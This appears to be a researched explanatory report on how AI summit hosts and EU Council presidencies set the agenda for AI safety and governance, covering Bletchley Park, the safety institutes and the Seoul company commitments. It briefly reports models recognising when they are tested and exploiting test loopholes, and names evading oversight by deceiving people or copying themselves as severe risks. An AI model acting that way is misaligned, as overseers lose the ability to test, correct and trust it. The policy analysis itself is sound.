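# How international AI summits and EU presidencies set the agenda for AI safety and governance

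## What summit hosts and EU presidencies each control

Governments have met in a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Later summits took place in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. The series initially focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Over the same years, the European Union negotiated, adopted and then amended the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. National governments chaired the member states' side of those talks in six-month turns, a role called the Council presidency. Ireland held both roles in October 2026, when it hosted an AI summit in Dublin during its presidency.

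AI summits and the EU presidency each give one government at a time a say over what the others discuss, in what order and from whose draft. A summit host has almost no rules to follow and produces non-binding texts, while an EU presidency must follow detailed procedures that may lead to a law.

### What a summit host decides

Each AI summit is a standalone meeting that a government calls outside any organisation's regular calendar. The series began without a charter, a membership list or a rule for choosing hosts, so each host decides matters that standing rules would settle elsewhere.

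The theme is the largest of these. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares the scope of the first three summits. Bletchley Park concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, which the memo defines as systems that match or exceed the most powerful of the day. Seoul added the benefits of such systems. For the Paris summit, France set up tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture, which have no special connection with the most capable models. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, and its lead authors wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI. They argued that a wider theme would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and draw the summits into disputes over issues like social media.

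A summit's theme affects who is invited. A meeting about the most capable models needs the few countries and companies that build them, while a meeting about AI and jobs has no obvious reason to leave anyone out. The host sends the invitations and decides whether companies, researchers and campaign groups meet with ministers or separately.

The host's officials write the first draft of the political declaration that governments endorse at the summit. Guests can ask for changes, but they start from the host's wording and choice of subjects. A host can also negotiate separate agreements with companies. At Seoul, governments got AI companies to promise to present risk-management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. The host also picks the date. Six months passed between Bletchley Park and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva will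 be sixteen months.

A summit declaration has no legal force, and no court or regulator can enforce a company's voluntary commitment as such. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign and lose little beyond some goodwill. This is also the main check on the host, because fewer governments will sign a draft that follows the host's preferences too closely. A host also cannot bind the next one, which may prefer another theme. Velasco and colleagues thought regular meetings partly made up for this, because a promise made at one summit had a known delivery date at the next. They also noted that much depended on the host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly and extract commitments, and warned that later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety. The choice of hosts is therefore one of the things that would-be reformers of the series want to change before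 or after Geneva.

### How the EU makes a law, and who is in the chair

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes EU legislation. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Both can amend it, and under the ordinary procedure, which applied to the AI Act, both must approve the same text. Approval in the Council usually requires a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, though ministers prefer consensus and often avoid a formal vote.

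The Council works through several levels of committees. Ministers meet in ten formations, divided by subject. Below them are more than 150 working parties and committees, according to *Introduction* (Coman, Costa and Sierens, 2024), the opening chapter of a book on presidencies during crises. National officials in a working party go through a proposal in detail. They send any issues they cannot settle to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and the ambassadors send any they cannot settle to ministers.

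The government holding the Council presidency chairs most Council meetings, at every level. The main exceptions are meetings of foreign ministers, chaired by the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, and of euro-area finance ministers, who have their own chair. Romania's presidency in the first half of 2019 involved more than 3,000 meetings. According to Häge's (2019) research review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, the chair, which gets no extra vote, draws up the agenda, maintains the single text under negotiation and writes the compromise proposals. It also holds private conversations with each government, known in Brussels as "confessionals", to find out what that government could accept.

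The presidency also speaks for the Council in trilogues, which are closed negotiations among the Parliament, the presidency and the Commission over the final text of an EU law. The Council and Parliament must then each approve the agreed text. Trilogues began as an informal way to speed up the procedure and are now the normal route. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*, cites earlier research showing that less than 10 per cent of legislation involved a trilogue in 2005, compared with about 75 per cent in 2016. She regards the trilogue as the one place where a presidency has an advantage in getting its own policy preferences into law, because it can present the result to the other governments as a hard-fought deal. Spain and Belgium held the presidency during the final stage of the AI Act negotiations in 2023 and 2024.

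The European Council is a separate body from the Council of the EU. It brings together the heads of state or government and gives the EU its general direction, but does not pass laws. The rotating presidency used to chair both bodies. Since 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, the European Council has had a full-time president, whom the leaders choose for a term of two and a half years, renewable once. The government holding the rotating presidency can still prepare decisions for the leaders. In the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Policy Programme* (2026), Ireland undertook to advance the negotiating document on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 far enough to hand it to the European Council's president, so that the leaders could decide.

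Governments holding the presidency can still host meetings at home. They regularly invite fellow ministers to informal gatherings, and they may host conferences and the occasional extraordinary summit. At these events they have much the same freedom as any summit host over the theme, guests and draft text, and they likewise cannot bind anyone. Changing a law still requires a proposal from the Commission and votes by the Council and Parliament. Ireland announced its AI summit in the same programme, for governments and "stakeholders", with a focus on "harnessing digital and AI opportunities".

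### The calendar and the trio

Member states have fixed the order of presidencies until 2030, in a decision they revised in 2016 because of Brexit. A government therefore knows its turn years ahead, and it starts preparing about two years before. With 27 members, each country's turn comes every thirteen and a half years, and by then most of the people who ran its last presidency have moved on.

| Term | Presidency | Trio | AI summit during the term |
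|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | Spain | Spain, Belgium, Hungary | Bletchley Park, November |
| January–June 2024 | Belgium | Spain, Belgium, Hungary | Seoul, May |
| July–December 2024 | Hungary | Spain, Belgium, Hungary | – |
| January–June 2025 | Poland | Poland, Denmark, Cyprus | Paris, February |
| July–December 2025 | Denmark | Poland, Denmark, Cyprus | – |
| January–June 2026 | Cyprus | Poland, Denmark, Cyprus | New Delhi, February |
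| July–December 2026 | Ireland | Ireland, Lithuania, Greece | Dublin, October (presidency-hosted) |
| January–June 2027 | Lithuania | Ireland, Lithuania, Greece | Geneva, due in June |
| July–December 2027 | Greece | Ireland, Lithuania, Greece | – |

The trio is three consecutive presidencies that write a joint programme for their eighteen months. Each country then publishes a programme for its own six months. Governments introduced the trio in 2006 so that the Council's priorities would not change abruptly every six months, and the Lisbon Treaty gave it a firmer legal basis. Vaznonytė doubts that the trio limits a single presidency much in practice. The three countries are deliberately chosen to be different, so their joint programmes tend to be broad enough for each to pursue its own priorities, and the text is often out of date by the third term.

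Inherited files are probably the tighter constraint on a presidency. Most of its files predate its term, and most will outlast it. Vaznonytė estimates that the agendas of presidencies since the Lisbon Treaty differ by about 30 per cent on average in the weight they give to policy issues, with the rest carried over from earlier presidencies. Foreign and economic policy take up a large, stable share of the agenda whoever presides, while the rotation shows more clearly in fields such as regional policy or civil liberties.

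### Three ways to shape an agenda

The standard terms for how a chair uses its position come from the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003), he argued that earlier writers had looked for influence too narrowly. He distinguished agenda-setting, agenda-structuring and agenda-exclusion, and took his examples mainly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001.

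Agenda-setting means raising an issue that was not already under discussion. Finland had spent years trying to interest other member states in a "northern dimension" to the EU's external relations, a policy for the region around the Baltic and north-west Russia. When it took over the Council presidency in 1999, it wrote the idea into its work programme, put it on the agendas of several Council formations and organised a ministerial conference about it.

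Agenda-structuring means giving an issue more or less weight once it is on the agenda, mainly by deciding how often and when people meet about it. The political scientist Andreas Warntjen followed a set of disputed proposals on workplace health and safety through twelve presidencies. Governments with high standards at home scheduled more meetings on the proposals and pushed them further, while those with low standards did little to advance them.

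Agenda-exclusion means keeping an issue off the agenda. The chair can remove the issue, stay silent about it, or offer proposals it knows others will refuse. Germany did this when it held the EU presidency in the first half of 1999. Under the previous presidency, governments had already informally agreed on a directive about scrapped cars. Germany delayed formal adoption until the end of its term and used the time to gather enough allies to block the deal.

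These categories fit a summit host with little change, and Tallberg's wider theory gives a reason to expect that. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg, 2002) asks why governments accept a chair at every multilateral conference. He argues that negotiations among many parties tend to fail in predictable ways. Agendas grow until nothing can be settled, or one proposal endlessly displaces another. Governments hide what they would accept, and so miss deals that would have suited all of them. A chair can prevent much of this by pruning the agenda (Tallberg calls the chair "the gardener of the agenda"), working from a single text and hearing each side in confidence. But the same control over information and procedure lets the chair tilt the result towards its own interests.

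A host sets the agenda when it makes the dangers of frontier AI the subject of a summit. It structures the agenda when it gives that subject one track among several, or the opening session with heads of government present. It can exclude simply by leaving a topic out of the draft declaration or a country off the guest list. Velasco and colleagues pointed to a mild form of exclusion when they conceded that a summit confined to safety may seem to sideline the opportunities that AI offers.

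A summit host has full agenda-setting power, since the meeting exists only because the host called it. Vaznonytė considers this power "almost non-existent today" for the Council presidency, now that somebody else chairs the heads of government and the trio programme covers eighteen months. In her account, the presidency can still structure the agenda and exclude items from it. She may slightly understate the presidency's power. SIEPS (2021), a study from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, examined environmental policy under the Finnish presidency of 2019 and the German one of 2020. It concluded that a presidency can still start some initiatives, provided it runs the rest of its business well and the idea looks useful to the whole Union. Early preparation, close contact with the Commission and good use of informal ministerial meetings also help.

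An EU presidency has less power than a summit host to keep a subject off the agenda. Any member state, or the Commission, can formally demand that the Council take up an item, and a simple majority of governments can overrule the chair on procedure. Governments rarely use these powers because the chair will change within six months. Summit guests have no such right. If the host leaves a subject out, it stays out until a later host wants it, unless the guests can make its inclusion a condition of signing.

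Tallberg expected governments that take turns in the chair, as EU members do, to allow each other some latitude because each will get a turn. Most countries that attend an AI summit will never host one, so they have less reason to give the host that latitude.

### "Responsibility without power" and the honest broker

Until about 2000, most observers thought the presidency was a burden that brought little in return. They repeated the phrase *une responsabilité sans pouvoir* (responsibility without power), which Tallberg took from the EU lawyer Jean-Louis Dewost. Commission officials told Tallberg that the presidency was a chairman and not a president. There was good reason for this view, since the Commission writes the proposals, the term is short, most of the agenda is inherited, and a crisis can push everything else aside.

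Presidencies are also expected not to use the chair to advance their national interests. *Honest Brokers* (2023), a fact sheet from the Centre for European Research at the University of Gothenburg (CERGU), says the presidency should mediate neutrally among the member states and in dealings with the Parliament and Commission. The Council's handbook for presidencies calls the chair "by definition, neutral and impartial". To make neutrality easier, the country holding the presidency commonly sends two people to a meeting, one to chair it and another to argue the national position.

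Neutrality also serves the chair's own interests. Governments will tell the chair their real limits only if they trust it, and the chair cannot find a deal without knowing those limits. In 2004 Ireland presided over the negotiations on a constitutional treaty for the EU, and the political scientists Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo argued that the agreement could not have been reached without Ireland's neutrality on the most disputed questions. By contrast, during the talks that led to the Treaty of Nice in 2000, France offered as "compromises" texts that closely followed its own position.

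Yet the handbook requires less neutrality than the phrase "honest broker" suggests. The same passage allows a presidency to choose which files to advance according to its political priorities for the half-year. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, distinguishes scheduling power, which is control over what the Council spends its time on, from proposal-making power, which is the ability to steer the content of a law through compromise texts. Other governments regard the use of scheduling power as legitimate, but a presidency that uses proposal-making power for national ends breaks the norm. This is because other governments lose little, and may gain from the extra effort, if Denmark spends its six months on the files it cares about, whereas someone else is worse off if it rewrites a file to suit itself.

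### What researchers have measured

There is consistent evidence that presidencies influence scheduling. *Steering the Union* (Warntjen, 2007) examined environmental law from 1984 to 2001. It used the governing parties' election manifestos to estimate how much each presidency cared about the environment, and compared that with what the Council decided during that presidency's term. When the presidency cared more, the Council adopted more environmental legislation and a higher share of the proposals then pending. The study's weak point is its reliance on manifestos, which record what parties want to do at home. That may differ from what a government hopes to achieve in six months in Brussels.

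Häge avoided that problem by measuring meeting time instead of priorities. He obtained lists of the meetings held on the Council's premises between 1995 and 2014 from its secretariat, 78,959 entries in total, and picked out the working parties by hand. Meeting time is a sensible thing to count because requests for rooms and interpreters usually exceed supply, and one official from the presidency country allots them partly according to the presidency's priorities. Häge sorted the meetings into 17 policy areas and calculated each area's share of total meeting time in every month except August, which gave 3,740 observations over 220 months.

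He then asked how much of the movement in each area's share followed the change of presidency. After removing the long-term trend, he modelled attention in month *t* as

attention*ₜ* = α + γ*ₚ* + δ*ₘ* + ε*ₜ*

where α is the average, γ*ₚ* the effect of presidency *p* (there were 40 of them), δ*ₘ* the effect of the month of the year and ε*ₜ* whatever is left over. The presidency's share of the variation is the variance of γ divided by the sum of the three variances. If presidencies merely followed inherited timetables and reacted to events, the figure should be close to zero.

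In most areas it was well above that. Changes of presidency accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in research policy, whose share of meeting time typically varied between presidencies by nearly a third of its average. The figure was 29 per cent for both telecommunications and development, and 28 per cent for fisheries. The lowest figures were 10 per cent for transport, 6 per cent for education and culture, and zero for the environment. The telecommunications figure is directly relevant to AI because Häge's category includes the information society, and the Council handled the AI Act through its telecommunications ministers and their working party.

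The zero for the environment seems at odds with Warntjen's result for the same field. Häge's explanation is that a single working party handled all internal environmental policy and met every week by convention, so a presidency could not add or cut meetings. It could still choose what to discuss in them and which proposals to send to ministers, and those choices could affect the final output, which is what Warntjen counted.

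Häge called his design a "hoop test". Finding no effect anywhere would have refuted the idea of scheduling power, but a positive result cannot prove that the presidencies' own wishes caused the shifts, because something else may have happened in the same six months. Vaznonytė (2018), in *Many Policies, Little Time*, hand-coded 40 presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017 to get the direct measure of priorities that Häge lacked, and concluded that the chair kept some influence after the Lisbon Treaty over both the agenda and the legislation that followed. These findings do not extend to the heads of government, since Petya Alexandrova and Arco Timmermans found in 2013 that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the European Council's agenda.

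Whether a presidency can change the content of a law is harder to establish, but the effect appears to be modest and seems to depend on holding the chair when the law is adopted. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, used a large data set built from interviews with experts about what each government wanted on disputed points in EU proposals, how much it cared, and what the final law contained. After controlling for other influences on bargaining success, he found that outcomes were significantly closer to the wishes of the state in the chair at adoption than to those of other states. Schalk, Torenvlied, Weesie and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that the chair added to a government's bargaining power only in the final stages. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing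 actual outcomes with two estimates of what the Council would otherwise have decided, one assuming a search for consensus and the other hard bargaining. The effect may have weakened after ten countries joined the EU in 2004.

A serious objection to all these results is that Thomson and the others may have partly measured scheduling power. Governments don't choose when they hold the presidency, but a presidency does have a say in when a file reaches a vote. If it brings forward the files whose likely outcome it already likes and delays the others, final laws will resemble its wishes even if it never changed the text. The political scientist Mareike Kleine argues that presidencies do behave this way, because a chair with a strong stake in a file has no credibility as a broker on it. Britain, for example, had serious reservations about a working-time directive, and during its 1992 presidency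 it stalled the negotiations instead of trying to rewrite the text.

Studies of EU spending offer evidence of presidency influence that is harder to explain away. Deniz Aksoy found in 2010 that member states holding the presidency during budget negotiations receive a larger share of the funds, and Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov found in 2017 that presidencies steer more EU development aid to their former colonies. Other governments can see these transfers and could vote them down, and Häge's review does not resolve why they don't. He judges that researchers have settled whether presidencies can direct the Council's attention, but not whether they influence the substance of laws.

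## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first summit

The United Kingdom had more freedom than any later host to choose the subject and the guests, because no earlier summit had set expectations. It held the meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss how to develop frontier AI safely. About 150 people attended, including heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society. The governments endorsed a declaration and agreed to support a scientific report. A smaller group of governments and companies backed a plan for testing new models before release, and the UK and the United States each announced a government institute to carry out such tests.

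### Why the UK called it, and whom it invited

In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed and that countries had to address its risks if they wanted its benefits. Considerably more powerful models were due in 2024, and participants believed they had little time to act, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK also had "considerable license" to match the agenda to its national goals for AI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

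The government set the summit's subject well before it began. On 4 September it published five objectives. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI and how to reduce them, and the fifth was to showcase the good that safe AI could do. In the last week of October it released a discussion paper on what frontier models could do and a guide to safety practices for developers. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies on the same day as the guide.

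Although the summit's subject was narrow, 28 countries took part, including the UK, along with the EU. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and all the G7 members. Six EU member states came, including Ireland and Spain. Spain was then leading the Council's side of the AI Act talks.

China was the most notable guest. The G7 already had its own code of conduct for AI developers, so a summit of the same countries would have added little. The UK explained the mix of guests in general terms, saying many participants thought that frontier AI required governments to work beyond their usual groupings, with countries whose views and interests differed from their own. Its opening-day press release (UK government, 2023) highlighted the presence of both the United States and China.

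### What governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration

On the first day, governments endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which begins by discussing AI in general. They noted that housing, employment, education and justice already relied on AI systems, and that the risks in these areas included bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and deceptive content. They called all of these issues "critically important", but the programme of work at the end concerns only frontier AI.

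Governments counted the most advanced general-purpose models as frontier AI, along with some narrower systems with potentially harmful capabilities. They warned that such systems could do substantial damage if someone misused them on purpose, or if people lost control of a system that did not act as they intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Arguably, the summit's main diplomatic result was that the United States and China both agreed that loss of control over AI was a problem for governments. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention human extinction, which some researchers were then warning about.

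The Bletchley Declaration makes mild requests of developers. It says that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and other measures. It also encourages everyone concerned to be open, in ways that suit the context, about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It sets no deadline and specifies no test.

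Governments committed themselves to little more. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ by country. They also agreed to act "as appropriate" through existing international bodies and future summits, and to consider the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. This wording allowed the EU, which was negotiating a binding law, to endorse the same text as the United States, which relied largely on voluntary measures and an executive order.

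The Declaration does not say how capable a model must be before governments should step in, who would decide, or what should happen if a model failed a test. It also does not mention open-source models or military uses. Participants discussed stronger measures at Bletchley Park, and the UK listed eight topics for later summits in its chair's summary. Several participants expected voluntary commitments to become law eventually. Others suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps only above a certain level of capability, or having governments test models early in training. The list also included limits on how often a model may fail and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Because the summary was the chair's own, the UK could record these ideas without asking any guest to endorse them.

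New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

### Testing models before release

On the second day, the UK convened a smaller group, without China, to discuss testing. It consisted of leaders from the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, together with ten companies, eight of them American. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, sets out the group's conclusions.

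Sunak presented the plan as an end to industry self-assessment. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him as saying that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Under the plan, governments would ensure that outside evaluators tested frontier models for dangers to national security, public safety and society, both before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

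The commitments were loose even for a non-binding text. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and would share results where safe and appropriate. The statement does not specify how much access a company must give to its model, or how long before release. A company could release a model even after a bad test result. Each government would oversee tests of models developed in its own country. Most leading developers were American, so other governments would depend heavily on what the US government chose to tell them.

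The two new institutes were supposed to supply the expertise. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November. Housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it would put NIST's risk-management framework into practice. Other countries later set up their own institutes, and governments began linking them into a network at the Seoul summit.

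### The International AI Safety Report

The report is the most durable product of the Bletchley Park summit. In the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), the chair announced that the UK had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the report. Bengio's team would summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. A panel with members from the participating countries would advise the team, and the UK would provide the secretariat.

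An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit. The team then found that yearly editions were too slow for the field and issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The October update covered advances in reasoning models and new evidence that AI systems are hard to monitor and control. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

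According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 writers drafted that edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the government-nominated panel, to a group of senior academics, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers considered all comments but had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility.

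Governments have less control over Bengio's report than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. Their nominees to Bengio's panel only give technical feedback, and no government has to accept the findings. This makes the report quicker to write and harder to dilute, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily ignore it.

In 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries nominated members of the report's panel, as did the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries. The countries were those the UK had listed when it commissioned the report, with New Zealand added and the United States missing. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The loss of US backing is largely symbolic, since the report does not need American approval,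 but it means that the government with the most influence over frontier developers no longer endorses the shared account of the risks.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio's team now focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it still includes effects on jobs and human autonomy. One reason it gave was that the United Nations had created its own scientific panel with a wider remit. That panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

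The report mainly serves as a common reference for officials, particularly before a summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that it should help countries shape national strategies. The report recommends no particular laws or commitments, so it is difficult to trace any to it. But some of its findings bear directly on what governments agreed in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, even if every government and company carried out the Bletchley testing plan in full.

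### The dispute over a narrow summit

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, on behalf of Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO.

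Critics thought the summit's subject was too narrow because it focused on speculation about remote risks when AI was already harming people. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or discredited methods of predictive policing. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems, while the UK had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively.

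Some of those left out of the summit met at the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the UK. It covered wider questions about AI, and its organizers invited groups that such discussions had often overlooked.

A week after the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that it had consulted more widely than the guest list suggested, gathering views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. Its chair's summary also recorded that working on frontier risks did not prevent anyone from dealing with existing harms, and that participants wanted both tackled with the same urgency.

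The organisers also defended the format on practical grounds, arguing that a small group with a single subject could reach agreement. Velasco and colleagues later made much the same case for keeping the series focused on advanced AI. The summit offers some support for this argument. The United States and China endorsed the same text, and the smaller group on the second day went further on testing than the full meeting had. But this is weak evidence that a broader meeting would have failed, because the Declaration required so little that most governments had no reason to refuse. It also included a paragraph on bias, privacy and human rights, which evidently did not deter anyone.

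The practical defence answers the complaint about scope better than it answers the other two complaints. A discussion confined to frontier AI could still have included more trade unions and human rights groups, which have their own interest in how companies test powerful systems. Governments could hardly arrange tests of unreleased models without the companies, but the critics were right to worry about the companies' influence, since the testing statement left the companies free to decide how far to cooperate.

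### What became of the two institutes

At the summit, the UK said its institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still shares the secretariat of Bengio's report with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

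The US institute has changed more. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISI would evaluate models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

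Observers disagreed about how much this changed. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, considered the institute's core mission intact under a new name. MacKenzie was right about testing, which remained central to the unit's work. But the department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which differed greatly from the shared standards that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park.

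In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to an Associated Press story in November, its staff were already reporting there informally, which raised concerns about its independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the same story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

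The US government has intervened in the release of new models more directly than the Bletchley plan envisaged. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #77* (2026) that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because they could assist cyberattacks. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it.

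## Seoul, May 2024: company commitments and whether they were kept

At the second AI summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide how dangerous a model would have to be before they held it back, a question governments had left open at Bletchley Park. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep within those limits. Most published a framework, and lawmakers in the EU and the United States have since built on the idea. But the frameworks are mostly vague, and by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped the promise to hold back models that were too dangerous.

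### Two hosts and three government texts

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit, and most meetings took place online, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, which had covered only safety at Bletchley Park. The ministers' statement mentions low-power AI chips, probably because South Korea is a major chip producer.

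On the first day, leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The same group of governments had discussed model testing on the second day at Bletchley Park. In the declaration, they called for national AI rules that are based on risk and work together, and took note of the companies' commitments. In an annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science, they undertook to coordinate their research and make their testing methods compatible.

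Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, on the second day. This larger group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The statement was more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts.

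The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' own wording was weaker. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit but did not commit to adopting any.

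China signed none of the three texts, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. People from its government, universities, companies and civil society joined the second day's discussions on safety in Seoul. Brazil and Ireland, which had taken part at Bletchley Park, did not sign the ministerial text either, though the EU signed for its members.

### The network of safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began with the Statement of Intent. Leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network among "key partners", and said its members might exchange information about models, build tests and datasets together, and monitor accidents and other harms. Ministers added that testing methods should account for different languages and cultures.

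The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, first in a range of languages and later on tasks that AI agents carry out. These exercises are mainly meant to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model.

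In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute took over its coordination. By then the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the work fairly accurately. Members compare methods, and the network has no power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

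### What the companies promised

Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies signed later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed.

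The Frontier AI Safety Commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs, which a database of AI policy documents reproduces in full as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Their core is a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model:

1. The company assesses the model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples.
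3. It describes the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no measure can achieve that, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining paragraphs cover how companies will keep these promises. They agreed to keep improving their methods, to assign responsibility and resources internally, and to be open about how they implement the framework. They also agreed to explain what part governments, academics and the public play in checking it. Separately, they affirmed a list of existing good practices, including adversarial testing and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

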